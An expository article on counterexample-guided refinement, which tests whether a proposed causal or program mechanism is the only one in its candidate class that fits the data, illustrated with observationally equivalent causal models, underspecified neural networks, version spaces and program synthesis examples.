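# Counterexample-guided refinement as a test of whether a proposed mechanism is the only one that fits the data

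## When more than one mechanism fits the data

Counterexample-guided refinement tests whether a proposed explanation of some data is the only one that fits. The test is needed because two explanations can match every observation anyone will ever make and still predict different results when someone intervenes. An investigator who has an explanation that reproduces every recorded result looks for a different one that does too, then runs an experiment for which the two predict different results. The investigator discards whatever the result contradicts and repeats the process until no second explanation turns up. The procedure comes from work on writing computer programs automatically, and researchers now use it on causal models and on explanations of neural networks.

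Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct such a pair in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Patients either take a drug (X = 1) or do not (X = 0), and either recover (Y = 1) or do not (Y = 0). In the records, each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of the patients. Two fair coin flips per patient, U₁ and U₂, represent everything the records leave out. In account A, the first coin determines whether the patient takes the drug, the second determines whether the patient recovers, and the drug has no effect. In account B, a patient takes the drug when the two coins match. Patients whose first coin shows 1 recover whether or not they take the drug, and the drug would also cure patients whose first coin shows 0 and second shows 1.

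| U₁, U₂ | X, Y under A | X, Y under B | Y under A, everyone takes the drug | Y under B, everyone takes the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each account produces each combination of X and Y in exactly one row out of four, so no quantity of hospital records favours either. But if everybody took the drug, half the patients would recover under A and three quarters under B. The records don't show this difference because the patients with coins 0 and 1, whom the drug would cure under B, never take it, since their coins do not match.

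### Mechanisms, interventions and candidate classes

A mechanism is a rule that computes a variable from other variables, or a full set of such rules. Accounts A and B are both structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM has background variables with a probability distribution (here the coins), observed variables (here X and Y), and one mechanism for each observed variable. That mechanism computes the variable from the background variables and from its "parents", which are other observed variables. In the models discussed here, no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, so the values of the background variables determine the values of all the observed variables.

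An intervention, written do(X=1), replaces the mechanism for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from looking at the patients who happened to take the drug. Under B, half of those patients recovered, but the recovery rate under do(X=1) is three quarters.

The drug example illustrates a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any SCM there is another with the same observational probabilities but different results under some intervention. For instance, if the observed variables depend on one another, a second model can reproduce the same pattern with a single hidden variable that drives them all, even though none of them affects the others. The answer to "is this the only mechanism that fits the observations?" is therefore always no if any mechanism is allowed. The question becomes useful once someone fixes a candidate class, the set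 of mechanisms that the search may consider.

Suppose the class admits only models in which drug-taking and recovery depend on separate, independent background variables. This excludes Account B, whose two mechanisms share both coins, and every remaining model that fits the records predicts a recovery rate of one half under do(X=1). Models with independent background variables are called Markovian, and *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that their observational and interventional behaviour is that of a causal graph together with its probabilities. The single predicted recovery rate depends heavily on the independence assumption, which nothing in the hospital's records supports.

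The version space is the set of candidate mechanisms that fit all the evidence so far. Suppose a lamp has two switches, A and B, and its owner always flips both together. The lamp is on when both switches are up and off when both are down. A rule for the lamp is a table with four rows, one for each combination of switch positions, so there are 16 possible rules. The owner's habit reveals only two of the rows, so four rules still fit: the lamp needs both switches up, it needs at least one up, it follows A alone, or it follows B alone. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give the general count for on/off variables with no noise and known parents, where m unseen rows leave 2^m mechanisms that fit perfectly.

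Any two of the four lamp rules are rivals, meaning that both fit the evidence but they behave differently on some possible input or intervention. Lifting switch A by hand while holding B down is a separating intervention for some of these pairs, because the two rules give different results.

A mechanism, or the answer to a single query, is identifiable when the available evidence determines it uniquely within the candidate class. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, defines identification for single queries. The evidence identifies a query when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer to it, and partially identifies the query when the compatible mechanisms give a bounded set of answers. In the drug case, recovery under do(X=1) is partially identified if the class includes all SCMs. Half of the patients took the drug and half of those recovered,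 so a quarter of all patients took the drug and recovered. Giving the drug to everyone changes nothing for the patients who already took it. The patients who went without might all recover on the drug, or none of them might. Every SCM that fits the records therefore puts the probability of recovery under do(X=1) between one quarter and three quarters, and account B puts it at three quarters.

### Different formulas and different behaviour

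Two formulas can look different and still describe the same mechanism. "Not (A and B)" and "(not A) or (not B)" give the same output for all four combinations of A and B. "A or (A and B)" mentions B but always has the same value as A. Counting such variants as rivals would make every version space enormous for no reason, and investigators would look for experiments to distinguish them when no such experiments can exist.

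A workable test therefore compares behaviour. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) does this for a benchmark in which language models must write Boolean SCMs. The scoring program runs each submitted model on the benchmark's interventions and compares the outputs, ignoring the text of the formulas. Parents are also defined by behaviour. One variable counts as a parent of another only if flipping it can change the output of the other's formula, so B is not a parent in "A or (A and B)".

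The raw comparison is even less informative for trained neural networks, since two training runs almost never end with the same weights. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) consider image classifiers that perform equally well on a dataset although one relies on the object's shape and another on the background. They call two networks mechanistically similar when the same interventions on the image's attributes (changing the background, say) leave each network's error unchanged. This test is coarse, because two networks could both make more errors when the background changes, count as similar, and still give different labels to the same altered picture.

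How closely two models must match to count as "the same" depends on the question. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) describes increasingly strict kinds of equivalence between SCMs. Two models may match in their observations, in their results under intervention, or in their counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to a particular patient had that patient acted differently. For counterexample-guided refinement, a rival matters only if some input or intervention can distinguish it from the proposed mechanism, so models that differ only in their counterfactuals do not count.

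Hidden variables make the line harder to draw. McCormick points out that a hidden quantity and its logarithm can account for exactly the same measurements if the rule connecting the quantity to the measurements changes to compensate. The two versions still differ on whether effects add up, or on how large a given change is. No experiment can test that difference until someone can manipulate the hidden quantity or measure it more directly.

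### Four claims about a mechanism

Someone who proposes a mechanism may be claiming that it fits the data, that it predicts held-out data of the same kind, that it is the only one in its class that fits, or that it is true. Each of these claims needs a different kind of support.

Fit is the easiest property to check. The investigator runs the mechanism on the training evidence, meaning the observations and intervention results it has to reproduce, and compares its output with them. A table that memorised the records would pass this test but fail held-out prediction, where the investigator tests the mechanism on data that was collected in the same way but set aside. Testing one mechanism in isolation cannot establish uniqueness, because uniqueness is a claim about all the other mechanisms in the class.

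Whether a mechanism is true is a separate question from whether it is the only candidate that fits the data. If the lamp's investigator had considered only rules that ignore switch B, "the lamp follows A" would have been the only rule that fit, even though the lamp might still need both switches. The true rule may also be one of four in the version space, with nothing yet to distinguish it from the other three. Uniqueness implies truth only if the true mechanism was among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their guarantee.

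More data of the same kind may never get a mechanism past held-out prediction. Another thousand evenings in the lamp owner's house would add a thousand records of both switches up or both down, and all four surviving rules predict every one of them. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish two reasons an input may be missing from the data. It may be rare, in which case a larger sample will eventually include it, or it may have probability zero under the process that generates the data, in which case no sample of any size will include it.

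McCormick proves the point for any two mechanisms that produce the same observations and disagree on a query. Suppose the lamp needs either both switches or just one, and someone has to name its state when only A is up. The records have the same distribution in both cases, so any method of turning records into an answer will say "on" with the same probability p in both. It is right with probability p if one switch is enough and 1 − p if the lamp needs both. At least one of these is no better than a coin flip, whatever the size of the sample. (Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a similar floor for errors about interventions.)

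The history of medicine has a harmful example of this problem, which McCormick also uses. Nineteenth-century observers who blamed disease on bad air were right that foul-smelling districts had more sickness and that cleaning them up often helped. Germ theory predicted the same pattern, because sewage and crowding also spread germs. More counts of smells and deaths would not have distinguished the two explanations. Progress came from other kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between households with different water supplies, laboratory cultures and deliberate inoculation.

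McCormick argues that preferring the simplest mechanism that fits is itself an assumption that selects one mechanism from the set, and that anyone who relies on it should state which measure of simplicity they used and which other mechanisms fit the data without it. That seems right, and in the lamp's case the preference would not select a single mechanism, since "follows A" and "follows B" are equally simple.

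### Underspecification in machine learning

This problem is widespread in machine learning because the standard check on a model is how well it predicts held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Which one it returns can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random elements of training.

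D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early counts determine only that difference. A ten-day illness with β = 0.3 and a two-day illness with β = 0.7 both grow at 0.2 a day, but under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first and under 5% at the peak of the second. The paper shows parameter pairs whose forecast peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Later counts would distinguish such pairs, because susceptible people start to run out, but by then the forecast is much less useful.

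For a realistic case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do best on corrupted ones. The spread matters more than the drop here, because if the only problem were misleading training photographs, all 50 copies should have failed in much the same way.

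Later studies found the same gap elsewhere. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits in which the ink's hue varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, but after a single digit was edited, their outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Noisy labels can worsen the problem by enlarging the set of near-best models, according to results reviewed in *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial time series.

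Some evidence from language models, however, suggests that scale reduces the variety of predictors that training returns. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds and found that larger models converge again late in training, while smaller ones never do. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that chance in training matters less as models grow. But both comparisons use ordinary text, and two models that converge there could still differ on inputs that ordinary text never contains.

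McCormick's position paper extends the argument from predictors to mechanisms. Underspecification concerns the choice among predictors, and choosing a better model class can reduce it. But the mechanism behind the data can remain undetermined even when the observational probabilities are known exactly. McCormick's remedy is "identifying structure", which consists of stated restrictions on how the system may work and how it produces the measurements, together with data collected so that the remaining mechanisms make different predictions.

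The paper's demonstration uses Gregor Mendel's peas. Crossing round-yellow hybrids with one another gives round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule of inheritance yields this ratio, but so do two weighted coins that give each dominant trait with probability 3/4 regardless of the parents (for round-yellow, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16). A testcross, which mates the hybrid with a wrinkled-green plant, distinguishes the two mechanisms because Mendel's rule predicts a quarter of each type, while the coins still predict 9:3:3:1.

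McCormick then trained small neural networks to predict offspring from the parents' appearance, 60 in each of two conditions, each with a different seed. In one condition, the training data were 6,000 simulated offspring of hybrid crosses only. In the other, they were 1,200 offspring from each of four kinds of cross, including the testcross, with each offspring labeled by cross. Every network then gave four probabilities for the offspring of a testcross. McCormick measured disagreement by summing the absolute differences between each network's probabilities and the group's mean probabilities, then averaging these sums across the networks.

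| Networks compared | Hybrid crosses only | Four labelled crosses |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Those within 0.01 of the best held-out log loss | 0.095 | 0.029 |

The additional crosses cut disagreement by more than two thirds among networks that predicted held-out data about equally well. The comparison changes both the labels and the crosses, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The second group was also trained on testcrosses, so its agreement is unsurprising. This is roughly McCormick's point that the remedy was a different kind of data.

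For a testcross, the near-best networks trained only on hybrid crosses put, on average, almost half of their probability on round-yellow offspring, where Mendel's rule gives a quarter. This shared error was several times larger than their disagreement with one another. Every parent pair in their training data had looked the same, round-yellow with round-yellow, so the data gave no information about a testcross, and networks trained from different seeds mostly made similar wrong predictions. Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal that rival mechanisms exist, but agreement among retrained models is only weak evidence that there are none. D'Amour and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, which samples only some of the near-best predictors.

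## The refinement loop, with a worked example

Training many networks from different seeds turns up rival mechanisms only by luck. Counterexample-guided refinement searches for them directly and uses each rival to choose the next experiment. The investigator fixes a candidate class and a set of permitted interventions, then repeats five steps:

1. Propose a mechanism from the class that fits all the evidence so far. If there is none, stop.
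2. Search the class for a rival, which also fits the evidence but behaves differently. If there is none, stop.
3. Find a separating intervention, for which the two mechanisms predict different results. If no permitted intervention separates any of the mechanisms that still fit, stop.
4. Ask the oracle, which is whatever supplies the true result: an experiment, a simulator, a written specification or a person.
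5. Discard every candidate that the result contradicts, add the result to the evidence and return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 3 use only the candidates and the recorded evidence, so a computer can run them without interacting with the real system. Only step 4 requires an experiment. Khanzadeh and colleagues give a version of this loop for SCMs, as does *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026). Both track the whole version space and look for an intervention that separates any two of its members, which is equivalent to this loop.

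### A system of four variables

The example system has four variables, A, B, C and D, each either 0 or 1. A and B are roots, meaning that no other variable in the system affects them, and all four combinations of their values occur. The true rules are that C copies A, and D is 1 exactly when B and C are both 1. The investigator knows that the variables come in this order and that there is no noise or hidden variable, and wants to find the rule for D.

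The rule for C is easy to determine because it can depend only on A and B, and the observations cover every combination of the two. The rule for D may depend on A, B and C, so its table has eight rows.

| A | B | C | D | Where the row appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | observation |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | observation |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | observation |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | observation |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | do(C=1) |
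| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | do(C=1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | do(C=0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | do(C=0) |

C always equals A in the observations, so the observations fill only the top four rows. Each of the other four rows could have either output, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit.

Suppose the investigator proposes "A and B", which fits the data but is wrong. A search finds the rival "C and B". The two rules give different values of D only when B is 1 and C differs from A. Setting A or B by hand never produces such a case, because C still copies A, so the investigator has to set C.

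Under do(C=1), with A and B varying as usual, two new rows appear. In the row with A=0 and B=1, D is 1, but "A and B" predicts 0. That eliminates "A and B", and the two rows cut the 16 rules to 4. The investigator now proposes "C and B" and finds another rival, "B and (A or C)", which gives a different result when A and B are 1 and C is 0. Running do(C=0) fills the last two rows, both with D=0, and only "C and B" remains. The next search finds no rival, so the loop stops.

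### Why the loop ends

The true result of a separating intervention can match at most one of the two predictions, so every pass through the loop discards at least one candidate. If the class starts with N different behaviours, the loop ends after at most N − 1 interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove this for SCMs, and Jha and Seshia make the same point about programs in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2017). The argument works for any choice of interventions, as long as each one separates at least two of the remaining candidates.

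For D the bound is 15 interventions, but two were enough because each filled two rows. Other classes do need N − 1 queries. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers a learner trying to identify a string of n binary digits by asking about one string at a time. In the worst case every answer is "no" and eliminates only the string asked about, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

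Eslami gives a condition that rules out such slow progress. Suppose some intervention always splits the survivors into two groups, neither of which holds more than a fraction 1 − ρ of them, and its result eliminates one whole group. An investigator who always picks such an intervention needs at most log N / −log(1 − ρ) rounds, rounded up. A thousand candidates then take 10 rounds if the splits are even and 66 if each round is sure to remove only a tenth, compared with 999 in the worst case. (Eslami's own selection rule looks for the largest disagreement between any two survivors, which need not give the most even split.)

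All this assumes that the oracle's answers are exact. When the result of an intervention is partly random, each candidate predicts a distribution, which the investigator can compare only with a finite sample. Eslami's loop discards a candidate when its prediction differs from the sample by more than a confidence threshold. A small sample may therefore eliminate no candidates, so progress on every pass is no longer guaranteed. Eslami's theorem requires a sample size that grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true model and its nearest competitor, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

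### Version spaces and equivalence queries

The idea of a version space comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977). Mitchell's method removes the rules that each new example contradicts, and the paper discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The refinement loop shrinks the version space in the same way, but also uses it to choose which example to ask for next.

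Angluin studied learners that choose their own questions. In a membership query, the learner picks a case and asks for the right answer. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong. In one of Angluin's examples, the learner is working out which poker hands beat which. If the learner proposes that a hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value, the teacher can reply with a pair of twos, which loses to a pair of jacks.

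An experiment answers a membership query, since the investigator sets some variables and observes the result. No single experiment can answer an equivalence query, and this makes a large difference to the amount of work required. If a teacher who knew the true rule for D could answer equivalence queries about it, the learner could use Angluin's majority-vote strategy. For every input, the learner would propose the output that most of the surviving candidates give, so each counterexample would eliminate at least half of them.

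With 16 candidates, the vote is tied in all four unseen rows. If ties count as 0, the learner proposes "A and B and C". This rule is wrong only for A=0, B=1, C=1, so the teacher returns that row, which leaves eight candidates. The next vote gives "C and B", and the teacher accepts it. The learner now knows the true rule, even though seven other candidates still fit every example. An investigator who can only run experiments has to eliminate those seven.

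Steps 2 and 3 of the loop make up for the missing teacher. Jha and Seshia call the two steps together a distinguishing-input query. Given some examples and a candidate that fits them, the task is to find another candidate that also fits and an input for which the two candidates give different outputs. Answering the query doesn't require knowing the true mechanism, and a constraint solver can often do it.

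Without such a search, or some restriction on the candidates, examples prove a program correct only if they cover every possible input. In *Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav illustrate the danger with Flash Fill, an Excel feature that infers a program from a few filled-in cells. After a user typed greetings that began with "Hi", Flash Fill produced a program that wrote "H" followed by the second letter of the person's first name. This gives "Hi" for Diane, but not for anyone whose name has a different second letter.

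Angluin also describes a less demanding substitute for the teacher, which is to test the proposal on random cases. A rule that is wrong in at least 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. But if the tests for D come from passive observation, C equals A in every test, so "A and B" passes them all.

### When the loop stops

At best, the loop leaves one behaviour, meaning that all remaining candidates give the same results under every permitted intervention. If nobody may set C by hand, this is already true of all 16 rules for D, and the loop stops at step 3 before running anything. Eslami calls this a mathematical limitation. Permission to set C would help, but a better search or a larger sample would not.

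The loop can also run out of candidates. Suppose the class for D contained only "A and B" and "A and (B iff C)", where "B iff C" is 1 when B and C are equal. Both fit the observations. Under do(C=0) with A=1, the first rule is wrong when B is 1, and the second is wrong when B is 0. This eliminates both, so if the answers were accurate, the true rule was never in the class. This is common when the class is narrow. The textbook section *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, discussing rules that can only join conditions with "and", remarks that a version space easily collapses to the empty set.

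An empty version space is a clear warning, but a wrong class can also end with a single survivor. If "A and B and C" replaced "A and (B iff C)" in that class, do(C=0) would eliminate "A and B" and leave "A and B and C" as the only candidate. That candidate is wrong when A is 0 and both B and C are 1, but the loop never selects the experiment that would expose the error because there is no rival to test it against. An investigator can catch this kind of error only by running interventions that the loop did not select.

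The third ending is that time or money runs out. Khanzadeh and colleagues give each intervention a cost and stop when they can't afford any remaining intervention that would separate the surviving behaviours. Several behaviours may then survive, but they agree on every permitted intervention that costs less than the cheapest one that separates them. An investigator who could afford only do(C=1) would be left with four rules for D. All four are right whenever C is 1, so someone who never needs to know what happens under do(C=0) could use any of them.

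### Infinite classes

The termination argument fails when the class of candidates is infinite, because removing even a million candidates at a time may leave infinitely many. For example, suppose a machine has an alarm and a pressure setting that can be any whole number. The candidates are "the alarm sounds at every setting above k", for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "the alarm never sounds".

If the alarm sounds at setting 50, at most 50 candidates remain, so the loop must end. If the alarm never sounds, the loop never ends, even if the investigator correctly proposed "never" from the start. A silent test at setting 50 eliminates only the thresholds below 50, so there is always another rival to test.

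Jha and Seshia analyse synthesis over infinite classes, requiring only that a synthesiser eventually settle on a correct program, not that it recognise when it has done so. They also prove that limiting counterexamples to a fixed size strictly reduces what a synthesiser can learn. With the alarm, for example, if no test may go above setting 100, every threshold from 100 upwards looks the same as "never".

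The refinement loop can sometimes work even when the class is infinite. With continuous variables, Khanzadeh and colleagues treat predictions as equal when they fall within a tolerance, and they use integer programming to check their stopping condition over the whole infinite version space at once.

### A search that stops too early

Even finite classes are often too large to search completely. A variable with six on/off parents has 64 rows in its table, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible rules. A common response is a bounded search, limited to short formulas.

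Suppose the investigator studying D allows at most one operator per formula, chosen from "and", "or", "not", "iff" and "xor" (1 when its two inputs differ). Only "C and B" and "A and B" fit the observations. They give different values of D when A is 0, B is 1 and C is set to 1. One run of that experiment gives D=1, which eliminates "A and B". No other allowed formula fits, and the investigator announces that "C and B" is the only mechanism that fits the data.

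That announcement is premature. "B and (A or C)", which has two operators, also fits all the observations and predicts D=1 in the experiment. Only do(C=0) in a case where A and B are both 1 can eliminate it, and the capped search gave the investigator no reason to run that intervention. The investigator found the right rule, but if "B and (A or C)" had been the truth, the observations and the experiment would have come out the same, and the investigator would have made the same announcement.

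The number of distinct behaviours that fit at each stage depends on the cap:

| Formulas allowed | After observation | After do(C=1) with A=0, B=1 | After do(C=0) with A=1, B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one operator | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most two operators | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| No cap | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Raising the cap to two operators lets the search find "B and (A or C)", but it still misses "C and (B or not A)", which has three operators and passes both single-run experiments. That formula is wrong only when A and B are 0 and C is set to 1. For D, the problem ends once all eight rows of its truth table are filled, because all formulas that fit those rows behave the same way, whatever their length.

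Real searches have the same kind of cap. When building ReplaySCM, Batzoglou first searched for rival formulas of at most 5 symbols, counting both variables and operators, so "B and (A or C)" is exactly at the limit. A later audit of individual mechanisms went up to 10. The benchmark's true mechanisms have between 3 and 14 symbols, so some of them are longer than any rival covered by either search. Batzoglou therefore writes that the bounded audits measure the remaining ambiguity and "do not prove uniqueness".

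## Counterexamples in program synthesis: testing correctness and testing uniqueness

The refinement loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Most synthesis tools use counterexamples to test whether a candidate program is correct, and they stop at the first program that passes, even if others would pass too. A method published in 2010 used similar tools to test uniqueness instead, because its users had no specification to check a program against.

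### Testing a program against a specification

A specification s(P, x) is a condition that holds when program P does the right thing on input x. The synthesis problem is to find a program that does the right thing on every input:

∃P ∀x s(P, x)

The goal of program synthesis is to find a program P such that the specification s(P, x) holds for all inputs x. A constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none, is good at finding one program or one input. Synthesis is harder because P has to be right on every input, and a single 32-bit input has about four billion possible values.

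Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits program synthesis into two easier searches. A synthesizer looks for a program that is correct on a short list of inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which that program is wrong. If the verifier finds one, it adds this counterexample to the list, and the synthesizer tries again. If no such input exists, the program is correct.

In 2006, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built this loop from two solvers in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. The programmer writes a program with holes, called a "sketch", and a slow but readable program that serves as the specification. For example, the sketch for marking the rightmost 0 in a binary word is "not (x + ?) and (x + ?)", and the tool fills the holes with 0 and 1. In a larger test, it completed a sketch of the AES cipher in about an hour.

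*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, describes a short run of a synthesizer searching for a program that returns the larger of two integers, x and y. In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a specification and a grammar, which is a set of rules for building expressions that defines the candidate class. Here the grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparisons and "if". The specification requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The synthesizer tries small expressions first.

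| Candidate | Counterexample | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | the result, 0, is less than y |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | the result, 0, is less than x |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | the result, 1, is neither input |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | the result, 2, is neither input |
| if x ≤ y then y, else x | none | |

Each candidate is correct on all the counterexamples in the rows above it. Unlike any experiment, the verifier can act as Angluin's teacher, because the specification already determines which results are acceptable on every input.

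The synthesizer went through about 200 expressions in this run but stored only about 80. When two expressions gave the same results on every input listed so far, it kept one and dropped the other. This is harmless in a search for a correct program, since the synthesizer restarts its enumeration after each counterexample. But the dropped expression may well be a rival, so a test of uniqueness can't drop expressions this way.

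A verifier's failure to find a counterexample proves a candidate correct only if the verifier always finds one when the candidate is wrong. Jha and Seshia call a query with this guarantee a correctness query and one without it a counterexample query. Their general definition of CEGIS requires only counterexample queries, since for some problems no procedure can decide correctness in every case.

Even a proof covers only the inputs that the verifier considered. Solar-Lezama and colleagues sketched a fast multiplication algorithm for integers of one small, fixed size. They write that the resulting code works for integers of any size, but the tool had proved it only for the small ones. (Bounded model checking, a way of looking for bugs in software, has a similar limit.)

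### Many correct programs, or none

When the specification is itself a program, it fixes the output for every input, so all correct programs give the same outputs. For example, Solar-Lezama and colleagues' tool generated a routine that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word by shifting the word 1, 2, 8 and then 4 places. The textbook version shifts it 1, 2, 4 and then 8 places, but both return the same count for every input.

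A looser specification can admit several behaviours. One of Alur and colleagues' examples requires only that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and that f(x, y) is at least x. A program that returns the larger of x and y satisfies this, but so does one that returns the largest of x, y and 5. For x = 1 and y = 2, the first returns 2 and the second returns 5. CEGIS correctly stops at whichever the synthesizer proposes first, since both meet the specification. Its success is therefore no evidence that the program is unique.

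There may also be no solution. Alur and colleagues point out that no linear expression ax + by + c meets this specification. The requirement that f(x, y) = f(y, x) forces a and b to be equal. If y = −x, the expression then reduces to c, and no constant is at least as large as every x.

CEGIS could run forever on this problem without showing that it is impossible. A constant as large as the largest number in the counterexamples so far is correct on all of them. The synthesizer can propose that constant, the verifier returns a larger x, and the synthesizer proposes a larger constant. The proof above works because it covers all the linear expressions at once. With a finite class of candidates, the loop can prove impossibility by itself, because it eventually collects a list of inputs on which every candidate fails at least once.

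The grammar also affects how long the search takes. Alur and colleagues tested three kinds of synthesizer on a function that reports whether the number of true inputs is odd or even. Solution times changed when they used different grammars that described the same set of functions. The same behaviour can have a short formula in one grammar and a long one in another, so a cap on formula length excludes different behaviours depending on the grammar.

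### Testing uniqueness without a specification

Malware writers often scramble their code to make it hard to read. An analyst who wants a short, clear version has no specification except the scrambled program itself, and checking a candidate against that program on every input may be impractical. But the analyst can run the scrambled program on any chosen input and see the output.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues designed a method for this situation in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010). It builds candidates from a library of components, such as "add 1" or "and". It gets its answers mainly from an input-output oracle, which returns the true output for one input at a time. The oracle can be the scrambled program or a person who knows what the output should be.

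Jha (2011), in *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION*, describes how a solver can search through programs. Each component gets a line number, and each of its inputs gets the number of the line that supplies it. No two components may share a line, and a component may use only the program's input and results from earlier lines. A program then becomes a list of whole numbers that the solver can solve for. With just "subtract 1", "add 1", "or" and "and", each used once, there are 3,360 ways to connect the components, though many of the resulting programs behave alike.

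Suppose the oracle has given outputs b₁, …, bₙ for inputs a₁, …, aₙ, and program P fits all of them. The solver then receives this query:

**Find a program P′ from the library and an input x such that P′(a₁) = b₁, …, P′(aₙ) = bₙ, and P′(x) ≠ P(x).**

This is the query from steps 2 and 3 of the refinement loop, and Jha calls x a distinguishing input. The oracle supplies the true output for x, which adds a new example to the list.

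If the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable, no such pair exists, so every program in the library that fits the examples gives the same output as P on every input, including untested ones. The method reaches this conclusion from a few examples and the limits of the library, without the specification that CEGIS needs to reach a conclusion about every input. However, it shows only that P's behavior is unique among those programs, not that P is correct.

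Jha illustrates the method with a program that takes a binary word and turns off its rightmost unbroken run of 1s, so that 01011 becomes 01000. Given only that example, the first two rounds went as follows:

| Candidate P | Rival P′ | Distinguishing input | Output of P | Output of P′ | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) and (x − 1) | (x + 1) and x | 00000 | 00001 | 00000 | 00000 |
| −(not x) and x | (((x and −x) or −(x − 1)) and x) xor x | 00101 | 00100 | 00000 | 00100 |

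The second candidate behaves exactly like the first rival, because −(not x) always equals x + 1 in this arithmetic. The next four inputs were 01111, 00110, 01100 and 01010. The input 00110 eliminated this candidate, because the true output is 00000 and the candidate leaves the word unchanged. The method then settled on (((x − 1) or x) + 1) and x, which is correct. It had used 7 of the 32 possible five-bit words, and all programs in the library that fitted those 7 behaved identically on the other 25.

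In timed experiments on the same problem, a version that chose its first few inputs partly at random and then used the solver took 7 iterations, while one that chose every input at random took 13. The gap was much wider for code based on the MyDoom worm. This code returns a different mail command for each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing for any other number. The method reproduced it in 5 iterations, one for each possible result, but the random version timed out because only 4 of about four billion inputs produce a command.

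### How many examples uniqueness takes

The examples leave only one behaviour if together they eliminate every other behaviour in the class. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) relates this to the teaching dimension of a class, the number of well-chosen examples that is enough to single out any program in it. The method doesn't look for the smallest set of examples, but Seshia takes its low iteration counts as a sign that these classes have small teaching dimensions.

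A small number of iterations may depend more on the component library than on the data. One of Jha's test programs multiplies a number by 45 in a deliberately confusing way, and the method found a clear version after two iterations. Two examples could not single out multiplication by 45 among all functions of an integer, but they were enough here because Jha took the components from the scrambled code, which contained operations such as shifts and additions but no multiplication. An analyst with a larger library might have needed more examples to reach the same program.

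CEGIS does not have to eliminate every rival this way. Its verifier can accept a correct program while other behaviours still fit the listed inputs, because the specification excludes those behaviours without further examples.

### When the library lacks the right program

The uniqueness query covers only programs that the library can build. If the library can't build the correct program, a wrong one can be the only one left, as can happen with any candidate class that omits the right answer. If the library for the previous problem contained only "add 1" and "and", each used once, its programs could have only three behaviours, all of them wrong: x, x + 1, and "x and (x + 1)".

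If the first example is 01011 → 01000, only "x and (x + 1)" fits. The solver finds no alternative, so the program is unique after one example. But the program is wrong on 00110, which it leaves unchanged. If the first example is instead 00110 → 00000, none of the three behaviours fits, and the method reports that the components are insufficient. Here, whether the method detects the faulty library depends on which input it tries first.

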